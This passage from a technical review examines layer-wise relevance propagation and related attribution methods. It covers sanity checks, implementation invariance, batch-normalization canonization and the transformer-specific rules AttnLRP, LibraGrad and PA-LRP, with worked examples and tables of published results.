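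Cosine similarity convergence and the comparison between classes also count against using z⁺ in every layer. Both use the trained network as it is, so the objection that randomized networks are unrealistic doesn't apply to them. Noise may account for part of the gap between an SSIM of 1 and one of 0.4 to 0.8, but it doesn't explain why the converging maps are the same for every class.

As Gibaru and Nyiri's results showed, a map with this defect can still do well when the test blurs parts of the image. The cat-and-dog example shows why, if one compares the z⁺ relevance of each feature with the drop in the score when that feature is zero:

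| Explained score | Relevance (cat, dog) | Drop without the cat feature | Drop without the dog feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| "cat" | (6, 2) | 6 | −4 |
| "dog" | (1.2, 0.8) | 0 | 8 |

z⁺ ranks the features correctly for "cat", the predicted class. For "dog", it puts most of the relevance on a feature whose removal has no effect. An occlusion test that checks only the explanation for the predicted class would miss this error. Failing the randomization test therefore shows that a map can't explain why the network scored one class above another, but the pixels it highlights may still be important for the prediction.

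Guided Backprop may also score well on occlusion for a simpler reason. Blurring removes edges, and Guided Backprop highlights edges, so it could select the patches that blurring damages most without using any information about the class. Adebayo and colleagues had noted that its maps closely resemble the output of an edge detector, which uses no model. Binder and colleagues did not include an edge detector in their occlusion test, so it is unclear how much of the score this explains.

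Guided Backprop's maps do reflect training to some extent. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) used images with several objects and trained one network to identify a digit and another to identify a shape. Both the gradient and Guided Backprop highlighted the object each network had to identify, and both gave clearly different maps for a random network. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that such checks give no reason to prefer the gradient to Guided Backprop. However, their networks differed in every layer, including the convolutions that Guided Backprop is known to depend on. The result is therefore compatible with Guided Backprop ignoring the dense layers, and is little evidence of whether it can separate two classes within one network.

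It is less certain whether LRP-γ loses information about the class. Its matrices have negative entries for any finite γ, so the theorem doesn't apply directly, but LRP-αβ with (2, 1) also has negative entries and converged anyway. Sixt and colleagues did not test LRP-γ. It approaches z⁺ as γ grows, so large values of γ probably lose this information too. Measuring the convergence for a given network and γ would show how much is left.

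## Why can two networks with the same outputs receive different explanations?

Rewriting a network without changing its outputs can change its LRP map, because most rules work layer by layer. Researchers disagree about whether this is a flaw.

### Implementation invariance

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, call two networks functionally equivalent if their outputs agree for all inputs. They require an attribution method to give such networks identical attributions, a property they call implementation invariance. They argue that attribution divides the credit for an output among the inputs, a task that does not refer to the network's internals. Training can also reach different weights that compute the same function, depending on the random starting point, and they consider it undesirable for explanations to differ because of this.

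The gradient has this property because equal functions have equal derivatives. The chain rule guarantees that a layer-by-layer computation arrives at the same value whatever the hidden quantities $h$ are:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}=\sum_h\frac{\partial f}{\partial h}\,\frac{\partial h}{\partial x_i}$$

Many LRP rules replace these derivatives with ratios of contributions, which don't combine in this way. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate the failure with a formula for a single chain of three quantities, but the ratios do multiply correctly there because the change in the middle quantity cancels. The failure arises when a layer divides a change among several inputs.

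Their example is a pair of small networks:

$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)-1-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big),\qquad g=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

The networks $f$ and $g$ both output 0 whenever $x_1$ is below 1, and they agree everywhere else too. At $(3,1)$ both output 1, but LRP-0 with the biases left out of the denominators gives them different explanations. In $f$, the rule divides the output in proportion to the contributions 3 and −1, which gives relevances of $(1.5,-0.5)$. In $g$, the subtraction of 1 happens earlier, so the contributions are 2 and −1 and the relevances are $(2,-1)$.

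If the denominators include the biases, LRP-0 equals gradient × input and gives $(3,-1)$ for both networks. The common statement that LRP lacks implementation invariance is therefore too broad. In ReLU networks, the dependence on implementation comes from how a rule handles biases and from treating positive and negative contributions differently, as LRP-γ and z⁺ do.

### A product of three factors

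Multiplication causes the same problem even without biases or negative numbers. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the function $y=x_1x_2x_3$ at $(2,3,4)$, where $y=24$. It applies AttnLRP, a version of LRP for transformers that splits the relevance of a product equally between its two factors.

- **Computed as $(x_1x_2)x_3$:** the product $x_1x_2$ receives 12 and $x_3$ receives 12. The first 12 is then split between $x_1$ and $x_2$, so the map is $(6,6,12)$.
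- **Computed as $x_1(x_2x_3)$:** $x_1$ receives 12, and $x_2$ and $x_3$ share the other 12, so the map is $(12,6,6)$.

The relevance in each map sums to the output of 24. But setting any one factor to zero lowers the output by 24 in both networks, so zeroing the input that receives twice as much relevance as each of the others has no greater effect.

You and colleagues also tested this on networks that classify small images of handwritten digits. The networks used linear attention, which multiplies three matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$ computed from the input. The product can be computed as either $(QK^\top)V$ or $Q(K^\top V)$ with the same result. Two networks with the same weights but different groupings received AttnLRP maps with an average correlation of 0.79, while their Integrated Gradients maps were identical. Standard attention can't be regrouped this way because it applies a non-linear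 function, the softmax, between the two multiplications.

### Moving relevance to pixels that have no effect

With the z⁺ rule, rewriting a network without changing its output can even move relevance to inputs that cannot affect that output. Rao and colleagues showed this in DiFull, their test in which only one cell of a grid of photographs is connected to the explained score. They inserted a linear layer with two extra neurons, one that computes the sum of all activations from the disconnected cells and one that computes the negative of that sum. The next layer adds the two values, which cancel, so the output stays the same.

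In a small example, a network has one connected feature $a=4$, one disconnected feature $b=6$, and the output $y=a$. The rewritten network computes the same output as $y=a+b-b$, with each term in its own neuron. The z⁺ rule uses only the positive contributions, 4 and 6, so $a$ receives 1.6 units of relevance and $b$ receives 2.4. LRP-0 also includes the negative term, so $b$ receives 6 and −6, which cancel, and $a$ receives all 4 units.

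On VGG19, nearly all the z⁺ relevance moved to the disconnected cells. LRP had previously scored almost perfectly on DiFull, so that score depended on how the network was written. Training is unlikely to produce such a pair of neurons, but someone who wants to hide which pixels a model uses could add one.

### Why batch normalization disturbs LRP

The most common practical case is batch normalization, a layer that makes training more stable. During training, it standardises each channel of activations with the mean and variance of the current batch, then applies a learned scale and shift. After training it uses stored averages, so it becomes a fixed function

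$$\mathrm{BN}(z)=s(z-\mu)+t,$$

where $\mu$ is the stored mean, $t$ is the learned shift, and $s$ is the learned scale divided by the stored standard deviation.

LRP's basic rules don't specify what to do with this layer. Take the neuron from the earlier examples, whose weighted sum is $2x_1-x_2=4$ at $(3,2)$, and let batch normalization with $s=-1$, $\mu=8$ and $t=0$ follow it. (Learned scales can be negative.) The output is $-(4-8)=4$. Three treatments of batch normalization under the z⁺ rule give three answers:

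| Treatment | Relevance |
|---|---|
| Ignore the layer and pass relevance through it | (4, 0) |
| Apply z⁺ to it as a separate layer | (0, 0) |
| Merge it with the neuron before it | (0, 4) |

The separate layer passes no relevance back because its only input contributes −4. The merged neuron has weights $(-2,1)$ and a bias of 8, so $x_2$ is the only supporting input. Removing $x_1$ raises the output to 10 and removing $x_2$ lowers it to 2, so the explanation from merging has the right direction, unlike the one from ignoring the layer.

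If $s$ is positive and the rule leaves biases out of the denominators, merging gives the same result here as ignoring the normalization layer, because all the neuron's contributions are multiplied by the same factor, which cancels. Under these conditions, the choice between merging and ignoring matters only when the normalization comes before the weights, since each input then has its own scale and shift.

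### Merging the layers

Canonization removes the ambiguity by merging batch normalization into a neighbouring layer. *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues, 2022) gives formulas for three arrangements of layers.

If batch normalization follows a linear layer, inserting $z=w^\top x+b$ gives

$$s(w^\top x+b-\mu)+t=(sw)^\top x+\big[s(b-\mu)+t\big].$$

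This is a linear layer with weights $sw$ and the bias in square brackets. VGG, ResNet and EfficientNet have this arrangement. A convolution is also linear, so the same formula applies to each of its channels.

In the reverse order, each input $a_j$ has its own $s_j$, $\mu_j$ and $t_j$:

$$\sum_j w_j\big[s_j(a_j-\mu_j)+t_j\big]+b=\sum_j(w_js_j)a_j+\Big[b+\sum_jw_j(t_j-s_j\mu_j)\Big]$$

The algebra is no harder, but convolutions usually pad the image's border with zeros after the normalization. Padded positions contribute nothing, but the merged bias includes a shift from every position. Suppose a filter covers three positions, all with weight 1, and $t-s\mu=0.5$. The normalization then adds 1.5 to the bias in the middle of the image but only 1.0 at the edge, where one position is padding. A standard convolution can't represent both values because it has only one bias per channel.

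DenseNets are harder still, because a ReLU sits between the normalization and the next convolution. Each convolution's output also goes to many later blocks with different normalizations, so merging backward isn't possible. Pahde and colleagues therefore swap the normalization and the ReLU. They replace the ReLU with a function that has its threshold at $\theta=\mu-t/s$, the point where $\mathrm{BN}(\theta)=0$. For positive $s$, values above $\theta$ pass unchanged and all others become $\theta$, which the normalization then turns into zero. For negative $s$, the values below $\theta$ have to pass. (The published formula has $-\theta$ in this case, which would change the output.)

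The swap preserves the output but can have the unwelcome effect of making LRP assign relevance to a feature that was originally inactive. With $s=2$, $\mu=3$ and $t=2$, the threshold is 2. An input of 1 originally produced an activation of 0, so it received no relevance. After the swap and merge, its activation is 2 and its merged weight is twice the original. If the original weight is 1, the feature now contributes 4, which the merged bias cancels. A rule that divides relevance according to contributions can therefore assign some to this feature.

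### Backward rules for normalization

Researchers can also leave the network unchanged and change only how relevance passes through its normalization layers. Bach and colleagues originally ignored these layers. *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers* (2016) instead uses a rule based on a Taylor expansion, which made the output drop somewhat faster when the most relevant pixels were removed. That rule is for an older kind of normalization that divides an activation by a quantity computed from its neighbours. This normalization can't be merged into a fixed linear layer because the divisor changes with the input.

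For batch normalization, *Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks* (2024) describes a backward procedure that computes relevance as if the normalization and its convolution were one equivalent convolution. This produces the same map as merging the two layers in the network itself, since LRP uses the same weights and inputs in both cases.

Guillemot, Heusele and colleagues (2020), in *Breaking Batch Normalization for better explainability of Deep Neural Networks*, compared heatmaps made by merging the batch normalization layer and by ignoring it. They judged by eye whether the maps highlighted what a person would, so their results concern plausibility more than faithfulness. Merging gave better maps for convolutional networks on handwritten digits and the small photographs of CIFAR-10. In fully connected networks with batch normalization, both treatments gave maps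 that highlighted the whole centre of the image, and they called these maps unusable.

### What canonization changed in experiments

Pahde and colleagues measured the effect on four pretrained ImageNet classifiers, using up to 640 images from each of 50 classes. They tested Excitation Backprop, which is equivalent to z⁺, and two composites. The ε+ composite uses LRP-ε in the dense layers and z⁺ in the convolutions, while α2β1 uses LRP-αβ with α = 2 and β = 1 in the convolutions. Faithfulness is the average drop in the output as regions are blurred, starting with the most relevant, and localisation is the share of relevance inside the bounding box. Higher is better for both. Each entry gives the score without canonization, then with it.

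| Network | Rule | Faithfulness | Localisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Excitation Backprop | 0.35 → 0.36 | 0.68 → 0.70 |
| | α2β1 | 0.38 → 0.39 | 0.65 → 0.77 |
| | ε+ | 0.36 → 0.39 | 0.64 → 0.71 |
| ResNet-18 | Excitation Backprop | 0.29 → 0.29 | 0.66 → 0.67 |
| | α2β1 | 0.32 → 0.32 | 0.69 → 0.75 |
| | ε+ | 0.30 → 0.30 | 0.65 → 0.69 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Excitation Backprop | 0.24 → 0.27 | 0.79 → 0.72 |
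| | α2β1 | 0.29 → 0.20 | 0.79 → 0.73 |
| | ε+ | 0.28 → 0.30 | 0.69 → 0.79 |
| DenseNet-121 | Excitation Backprop | 0.15 → 0.31 | 0.53 → 0.73 |
| | α2β1 | 0.25 → 0.33 | 0.68 → 0.81 |
| | ε+ | 0.26 → 0.33 | 0.71 → 0.77 |

Canonization helped DenseNet-121 most. Without it, many of that network's maps concentrated on small groups of pixels that had little effect on the output. The benefit of merging apparently outweighed any harm from the swapped ReLU. On ResNet-18, localisation improved but faithfulness didn't change, so canonization may only have made the maps tidier.

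Canonization had mixed results on EfficientNet-B0. With Excitation Backprop, it raised faithfulness but lowered localisation, and with the α2β1 composite it lowered both. Pahde and colleagues conclude that this composite doesn't suit EfficientNets. But before canonization, the composite had the highest faithfulness of the three rules, so the problem seems to come from combining the rule with the merged network.

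Canonized networks also tended to give more similar maps for different classes. Pahde and colleagues attribute this to the maps focusing better on the one labelled object. The similarity would also rise if the maps lost class information, and the test doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

For the Relation Network on CLEVR-XAI, canonization raised LRP's rank accuracy on complex questions from 0.54 to 0.63 and left it unchanged at 0.70 on simple ones. Excitation Backprop's rank accuracy fell slightly on both question types. Faithfulness changed by at most 0.01.

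In a second experiment, they searched for the best values of γ in a VGG-13 with batch normalization. They divided the layers into four groups, tried six values of γ between 0 and 10 in each, and tested every combination with and without canonization, 2,592 configurations in all. High values in the lowest convolutions worked well on all the measures, but otherwise the best configuration differed from measure to measure. Canonization strongly affected which γ in the lowest layers gave the best faithfulness, so a γ tuned on the original network may be a poor choice for the merged one.

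### The constant-shift test

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, proposed another test with matching outputs. They trained a network on handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. They then made a copy for pixel values from −1 to 0, with the same weights and with first-layer biases that compensate for the shift. If $m$ is the constant added to the input, the new bias is

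$$b_2=b_1-w^\top m,\qquad\text{so}\qquad w^\top(x+m)+b_2=w^\top x+b_1.$$

All activations and predictions are the same for corresponding images. Gradient and Guided Backprop maps were also identical, but gradient × input and LRP maps were not. In the example neuron, subtracting 1 from both inputs changes $(3,2)$ to $(2,1)$, and a bias of $+1$ is needed to keep the output at 4. The LRP-0 relevances still change from $(6,-2)$ to $(4,-1)$ because they depend on the input values.

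The Integrated Gradients maps changed when the reference input was zero and stayed the same when it was a black image in each encoding. Kindermans and colleagues then added a checkerboard pattern instead of a constant. The pattern appeared in the maps of every tested method that uses the input or a reference, except PatternAttribution, which estimates its reference from the data.

One objection is that these networks aren't functionally equivalent in the sense of Sundararajan and colleagues, because they give different outputs for the same numerical input. Kindermans and colleagues acknowledge this by treating their requirement, which they call input invariance, as a separate axiom. Gradient × input satisfies implementation invariance but fails their test.

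The test also changes what the map measures. Zero means black in the original encoding and white in the shifted one, so a method that compares the image with zero uses a black reference for one network and a white reference for the other. One could reasonably expect the maps to differ.

For LRP, the failure comes entirely from the rule in the first layer, since everything above it is identical. The $z^{\mathcal B}$-rule passes if the pixel bounds shift with the pixels. With bounds of 0 and 4, it gave $(3,1)$ for the example neuron, and with the shifted input $(2,1)$ and bounds of −1 and 3, it gives $(3,1)$ again. The flat rule also passes. *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations* (2022) describes using it in the first layer as established practice for this reason.

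These objections rebut the criticism of LRP as people now use it on images, where black is a known value. They don't help when nobody knows what a neutral input would be, and Kindermans and colleagues point out that this is harder to judge for sound or text. Passing the test is also weak evidence that a method is good, since Guided Backprop passes it while largely ignoring the class.

### Is the dependence a defect?

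*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) explains the case for treating such differences as a flaw. Without implementation invariance, which requires networks with the same outputs to receive the same attributions, attributions may contain information about the architecture instead of the function. The clearest example is the network that computes $a+b-b$, where z⁺ assigns relevance to $b$ even though $b$ has no effect on the output.

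However, invariance rules out very little. Dividing $f(x)$ evenly over all pixels satisfies it. Gradient × input and Integrated Gradients are both invariant, yet for the product of three factors, gradient × input gives each factor 24, while Integrated Gradients with a reference of zero gives each 8. You et al. found that Integrated Gradients agreed perfectly between the two groupings but correlated negatively with the effects of removing single pixels.

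LRP can be defended as a description of how a particular network reached its output. Pahde and colleagues write that LRP passes messages through the network, so the network's structure affects the result by design. Sarpong and Commey argue more generally that asking which of two attributions is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers.

This defence works well for hidden neurons. The intermediate product $x_1x_2$ exists in only one of the two networks, so its relevance has to depend on the implementation. The defence is much weaker for the inputs, which both networks share, and in maps over inputs the dependence looks like a defect. No experiment that changes only the inputs can distinguish the two groupings, so the extra relevance of $x_3$ in $(6,6,12)$ seems to reflect only its place in the order of multiplication. In the network that computes $a+b-b$, z⁺ also describes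 the computation incorrectly, because it leaves out the −6.

If it is a defect that equivalent networks receive different explanations, canonization should turn all equivalent networks into the same form, but merging batch normalization removes only one kind of difference. Merging every pair of consecutive linear layers would also remove the layer that Rao and colleagues inserted, because the weights of 1 and −1 on $b$ would add up to zero. But if two ReLU neurons each compute $b$ and the next layer adds one and subtracts the other, there are no consecutive linear layers to merge, and z⁺ produces the same error. For the product, a single three-way multiplication with equal shares would give $(8,8,8)$, but You and colleagues note that existing canonization doesn't cover multiplications or the softmax.

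If LRP is meant to describe a computation, no form of the network is correct in general, and researchers must state which one they are explaining. Merged batch normalization is a sensible default because its statistics are constant after training. Whether or not LRP is meant to describe a computation, researchers should fix the form before comparing rules so that the evaluation isn't circular. They can also compute the relevance map for several equivalent forms and be suspicious of any relevance that appears in only one.

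## What has to change in the backward pass of a transformer?

The basic LRP rules are defined for weighted sums with fixed weights, so they don't cover two operations in a transformer. The first is normalization with statistics computed anew for every input. Researchers can't merge this step into a neighbouring layer as they can with batch normalization, whose statistics are constant after training. The second is the multiplication of activations by other activations.

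Since 2022, researchers have proposed several repairs that change only the backward pass. These repairs treat normalization and smooth activation functions in largely the same way, but differ in how they treat attention.

### Attention, layer normalization and smooth activations

A transformer treats its input as a sequence of tokens, such as words or image patches, and represents each token by a vector. In an attention head, learned matrices turn each vector into a query, a key and a value. The head multiplies the query of token $j$ by the key of token $i$ to get a score $s_{ij}$. The softmax function converts the scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and the head outputs a weighted average of the values:

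$$p_{ij}=\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{i'}e^{s_{i'j}}},\qquad y_j=\sum_i p_{ij}v_i$$

A token can therefore influence the output along two paths. On the value path, it supplies the information that the head passes on. On the softmax path, its query or key changes how much attention each token gets.

Layer normalization centres the components of a token's vector and divides them by their standard deviation:

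$$y_i=\frac{x_i-\mathbb E[x]}{\sqrt{\varepsilon+\mathrm{Var}[x]}}$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. The gates of smooth activation functions such as GELU and SiLU also depend on the input.

### How gradient × input miscounts

With $\varepsilon=0$, layer normalization turns the vector $(3,3,1,1)$, which has mean 2 and variance 1, into $(1,1,-1,-1)$. The first output component is 1, and its gradient with respect to the input is $(0.5,-0.5,0,0)$. Gradient × input therefore gives $(1.5,-1.5,0,0)$, which sums to 0 rather than 1. This sum measures how the output changes as we scale up the whole input vector, and such scaling doesn't change the output of layer normalization.

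*XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) derives the general result that layer normalization multiplies the total relevance by $\varepsilon/(\varepsilon+\mathrm{Var}[x])$. With a variance of 1 and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.00001, about one part in 100,000 of the relevance is left.

Products have the opposite problem, because gradient × input counts their output twice. For $y=x_1x_2$ at $(2,3)$, it gives each factor the full 6, for a total of 12. *LibraGrad* (Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar, 2024) proves that this doubling happens whenever gradient × input accounts fully for both factors, and that the total for a quotient is zero under the same condition.

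Attention combines a product with a softmax. For example, a head with a single query of 1, two keys of $\ln 3 \approx 1.1$ and 0, and two values of 6 and 2 has attention weights of 0.75 and 0.25, so its output is $0.75\cdot 6+0.25\cdot 2=5$. Gradient × input assigns 4.5 and 0.5 to the two values, which already add up to the output. It also assigns 0.82 each to the query and the first key, because increasing either one would shift attention towards the larger value. This brings the total to 6.65.

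Ali and colleagues show that this excess is twice the attention-weighted covariance between the scores and the values. They derive this for centred scores and values, but the same formula gives the 1.65 here. Scores and values come from the same tokens, so they are likely to be correlated.

### Holding weights and statistics constant

Ali and colleagues fix both problems by detaching the attention weights and the denominator of layer normalization, then computing gradient × input as usual. Attention now acts as a linear layer with weights $p_{ij}$, and the result is LRP-0 for that layer:

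$$R(x_i)=\sum_j\frac{x_i\,p_{ij}}{\sum_{i'}x_{i'}\,p_{i'j}}\,R(y_j)$$

In the attention example, the values receive 4.5 and 0.5, and the query and keys receive nothing. Holding the standard deviation constant in layer normalization leaves out how an input changes the scale of the whole vector. One can compare the resulting map with the drop in the output when each component is set to zero.

| | $x_1=3$ | $x_2=3$ | $x_3=1$ | $x_4=1$ | Total |
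|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 1.5 | −1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Standard deviation held constant | 2.25 | −0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 1 |
| Drop when set to zero | 2.15 | −0.61 | 0.04 | 0.04 | – |

The detached version is closer to the drops in output for the two large inputs, although it wrongly counts the small ones as evidence against the output. But in the attention example, detaching makes the map match the drops less closely. Setting the query to zero would spread attention evenly and lower the output from 5 to 4, yet the query gets no relevance. Within that head, this rule gives no relevance to a token that only affects the attention weights. In self-attention, the token may still receive relevance through its own value or a skip connection.

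Ali and colleagues tested the two changes separately, on seven text datasets and two graph datasets. For text, they started with a sequence of "unknown" tokens and restored the original tokens, most relevant first. They scored this test by the area under the curve of the correct class's probability, where higher is better. In a second test, they removed the least relevant tokens first and measured the squared change in the output, where lower is better. The table gives results for two film review datasets, SST-2 and IMDB, and a dataset on emotions in tweets.

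| Held constant | SST-2, restoring | IMDB, restoring | Tweets, restoring | SST-2, removing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (gradient × input) | 0.847 | 0.920 | 0.652 | 2.10 |
| Attention weights | 0.855 | 0.911 | 0.675 | 2.02 |
| Layer normalization | 0.907 | 0.935 | 0.735 | 1.78 |
| Both | 0.908 | 0.939 | 0.750 | 1.56 |

Most of the gain came from the change to layer normalization. Detaching only the attention weights helped less and slightly lowered the restoring score on IMDB. Combining the two changes did best on all nine datasets by both measures, so adopting both was reasonable in 2022.

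Ali and colleagues kept the ordinary gradient everywhere else. Arras and colleagues point out that the early implementations therefore had no LRP rule for the activation functions in a transformer's feed-forward blocks, the layers between attention steps. Later methods also hold the gate constant for these functions.

### When does the total come out right?

LibraGrad puts these repairs into a general theory. Mehri and colleagues call a function FullGrad-complete if gradient × input, applied to the inputs and to all biases, adds up to the output:

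$$f(x)=J_xf\cdot x+\sum_iJ_{b_i}f\cdot b_i$$

Here $J_xf$ and $J_{b_i}f$ are the derivatives with respect to the input and the biases. ReLU networks satisfy this almost everywhere because they are linear around almost every input. Mehri and colleagues prove that sums and compositions of complete functions are also complete, so a transformer becomes complete once each problematic step is made complete.

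For a product of two factors, the modified backward pass multiplies the two terms of the derivative by constants $a$ and $b$ with $a+b=1$. If both factors are complete, so is the product. For $xy$ at $(2,3)$, equal constants give the relevances $(3,3)$. Setting $a=0$ prunes the first path and gives $(0,6)$. An advantage of pruning is that only the factor on the remaining path needs to be complete.

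LibraGrad uses both options:

- **Attention:** prune the softmax path and keep the values, as Ali and colleagues do.
- **Layer normalization:** hold the standard deviation constant.
- **GELU and SiLU:** hold the gate constant.
- **SwiGLU**, a feed-forward block that multiplies two branches: halve the gradient in each branch.

The softmax is not complete, so Mehri and colleagues prune its path instead of halving the gradient there. But completeness doesn't determine how much the pruned path matters, because it constrains only the total relevance, not how it is divided. Many different LRP rules conserve relevance at a single neuron, just as $(3,3)$ and $(0,6)$ both add up to 6.

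### Sending relevance through the softmax

Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024) accept in *AttnLRP* that detaching improved explanations considerably, but object that it leaves the non-linear steps unexplained. They also want to explain hidden neurons, including those inside attention, but queries and keys can't be explained if no relevance reaches them.

They approximate each function by a first-order Taylor expansion. With derivatives $J_{ji}$, the function becomes $\sum_iJ_{ji}x_i$ plus a remainder $\tilde b_j$, which they treat as a bias. Each input receives

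$$R_{i\leftarrow j}=J_{ji}\,x_i\,\frac{R_j}{f_j(x)},$$

and the bias absorbs the rest. For a softmax with scores $s_i$ and weights $p_i$, working this out gives

$$R(s_i)=s_i\Big(R(p_i)-p_i\sum_jR(p_j)\Big).$$

(*Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) prints this rule with an extra sum over $i$, which appears to be a mistake.) A score gains relevance if its token's weight received more than its proportional share.

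AttnLRP splits a product's relevance equally between its two factors. This split matches the factors' Shapley values, which average each input's effect over all orders of introducing the inputs. If both factors start at zero, introducing the first leaves the product at zero and introducing the second gives the whole product, so each factor's average effect is half the product.

In the attention example, the calculation runs as follows:

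1. The output's relevance of 5 splits equally, with 2.5 going to the values and 2.5 to the weights. The values receive 2.25 and 0.25, and so do the weights.
2. The first score receives $1.1\cdot(2.25-0.75\cdot2.5)=0.41$. The second score is zero and receives nothing.
3. The first score is a product of the query and the first key, so each receives 0.21.

The softmax's bias absorbs the remaining 2.09.

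| Rule | Query | Key 1 | Value 1 | Value 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.82 | 0.82 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 6.65 |
| Attention weights held constant | 0 | 0 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| AttnLRP | 0.21 | 0.21 | 2.25 | 0.25 | 2.91 |
| Drop when set to zero | 1 | 1 | 4.5 | 0.5 | – |

AttnLRP takes the query into account, but to do so it halves the relevance of the values. Losing some relevance to the bias is reasonable, since each token would get half of the attention even if both scores were zero. The halving is harder to justify, and it accumulates across layers. A route through the values of three attention layers gets an eighth of the relevance it would get with constant attention weights, while a route through the skip connections keeps all of it.

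The table also shows that AttnLRP's attention rules are equivalent to gradient × input with the gradient halved at each product. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses a similar form of AttnLRP, the input times a modified gradient, to measure which variables a trained forecasting model relies on.

In 2024, Achtibat and colleagues reported that AttnLRP was more faithful than the alternatives on the language models LLaMa 2, Mixtral 8x7b and Flan-T5, and on vision transformers. Lee and Millan Arias cite one of the study's results from SQuAD, a dataset in which each question's answer is a passage of a given text. The most relevant token was in the answer for 94% of the questions.

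### What later comparisons found

Mehri and colleagues compared many methods on ViT-B, a standard vision transformer, using 1,000 images from each of four datasets. They covered the most relevant parts of each image first and tracked how the model's predictions deteriorated. A higher score is better.

| Method | ImageNet | ImageNet-Hard | X-rays | Pets | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 26.5 | 52.4 | 15.1 | 13.7 | 26.9 |
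| Gradient × input | 34.4 | 67.6 | 25.5 | 20.4 | 37.0 |
| Ali and colleagues' rules | 33.3 | 64.1 | 19.2 | 19.0 | 33.9 |
| LibraGrad with gradient × input | 38.6 | 68.8 | 21.6 | 23.5 | 38.1 |
| AttnLRP | 38.5 | 70.8 | 22.8 | 30.3 | 40.6 |
| Raw attention weights | 44.6 | 65.9 | 24.8 | 37.2 | 43.1 |
| FullGrad+ | 44.2 | 80.1 | 32.8 | 35.3 | 48.1 |
| LibraGrad with FullGrad+ | 63.1 | 87.6 | 43.2 | 57.3 | 62.8 |

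The rules from 2022 did worse than plain gradient × input on all four datasets, despite their clear advantage on text. LibraGrad adds a constant gate for GELU to essentially the same rules and did better on all four, so the gate may explain much of the difference. This is consistent with Gibaru and Nyiri's results on ConvNeXt-Tiny, where holding the gate and the standard deviation constant also helped.

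LibraGrad reached its highest average with FullGrad+, which adds up gradient × input maps and bias contributions from every layer. FullGrad+ was already the best unmodified method in the table, and LibraGrad raised its average by almost 15 points and that of gradient × input by one point. A map summed over layers no longer divides the output among the pixels, so its high score isn't direct evidence about the relevance of the input. LibraGrad lowered the score of gradient × input on X-rays, an exception to Mehri and colleagues' claim that it improves gradient methods universally.

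AttnLRP performed practically the same as LibraGrad with gradient × input on ImageNet and better on the other three datasets. This could mean that the softmax path carries useful information, but the comparison doesn't isolate that path.

Lee and Millan Arias report very different results on a similar model, ViT-B/16. They blurred patches in both orders and measured the area between the output curves. AttnLRP scored 1.46, gradient × input −0.003 and a random map −0.023. Their own implementation also scored 1.46, although it sent relevance only along the value path and skipped the softmax. The softmax path therefore seems unlikely to have caused the large gap.

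Their implementation also used LRP-γ with γ = 130, which comes close to the z⁺ rule, in the convolution that turns pixels into patches, and this setting may have mattered more. In convolutional networks, rules that favour positive contributions in the lowest layers often improve results by a wide margin. Varying only the attention rule and keeping γ fixed would be much more informative than comparing whole methods.

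### Relevance for positions

The choice between the two paths also determines whether an explanation can assign relevance to a token's position. Attention by itself ignores word order, so transformers add positional encodings, numbers that represent each token's position. In *Revisiting LRP*, Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) argue that earlier LRP methods overlooked this information, and propose rules for it, called PA-LRP.

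In some models, a token's initial vector is the sum of a content vector $E$ and a position vector $P$. PA-LRP splits each component's relevance between content and position in proportion to their values. For a component with $E=3$, $P=1$ and a relevance of 8, the content gets 6 and the position gets 2. Bakish and colleagues prove that discarding the position's share violates conservation. Whether earlier methods did so depends on the chosen input. Ali and colleagues used the sum of both vectors as the input in their conservation test, so the token's relevance included the position's share without separating it from the content's.

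Many recent language models, including LLaMA, use rotary encodings instead. These rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position, which changes the scores but not the values. A method that holds the attention weights constant therefore cannot assign relevance to the rotation. PA-LRP builds on AttnLRP, which passes relevance to queries and keys. PA-LRP treats the rotation at each layer as a separate input and assigns it half the relevance of the rotated query plus half that of the rotated key. It then adds up the positive relevance of the content and of the positions at all layers.

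Bakish and colleagues repeated the restoring and removing tests on language models. The first two rows below come from models fine-tuned on film reviews, and the last row comes from multiple-choice questions without fine-tuning. Each cell gives the restoring score (higher is better), then the squared error from the same test (lower is better).

| Model | AttnLRP | Position only | PA-LRP |
|---|---|---|---|
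| LLaMA-2 7B | 0.779 / 7.63 | 0.771 / 6.79 | 0.796 / 6.52 |
| Tiny-LLaMA | 0.803 / 8.07 | 0.788 / 3.92 | 0.806 / 4.92 |
| LLaMA-3 8B | 0.365 / 66.4 | 0.374 / 61.0 | 0.377 / 61.3 |

(The text claims that PA-LRP lowers the error on Tiny-LLaMA by 51%, but that figure belongs to the position-only version. The full method lowers it by 39%.)

Position alone does surprisingly well, about matching AttnLRP, but summing positive relevance over layers may explain part of this. When Bakish and colleagues removed the step that collects positive relevance separately at each layer, the restoring score on LLaMA-2 fell from 0.796 to 0.759, below AttnLRP's 0.779. They did not report AttnLRP with a similar sum over layers. The gain could therefore come partly from combining layers and dropping negative values rather than from position, just as FullGrad+ benefits from combining layers. The final sum also doesn't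 conserve relevance, though the rules for individual steps do.

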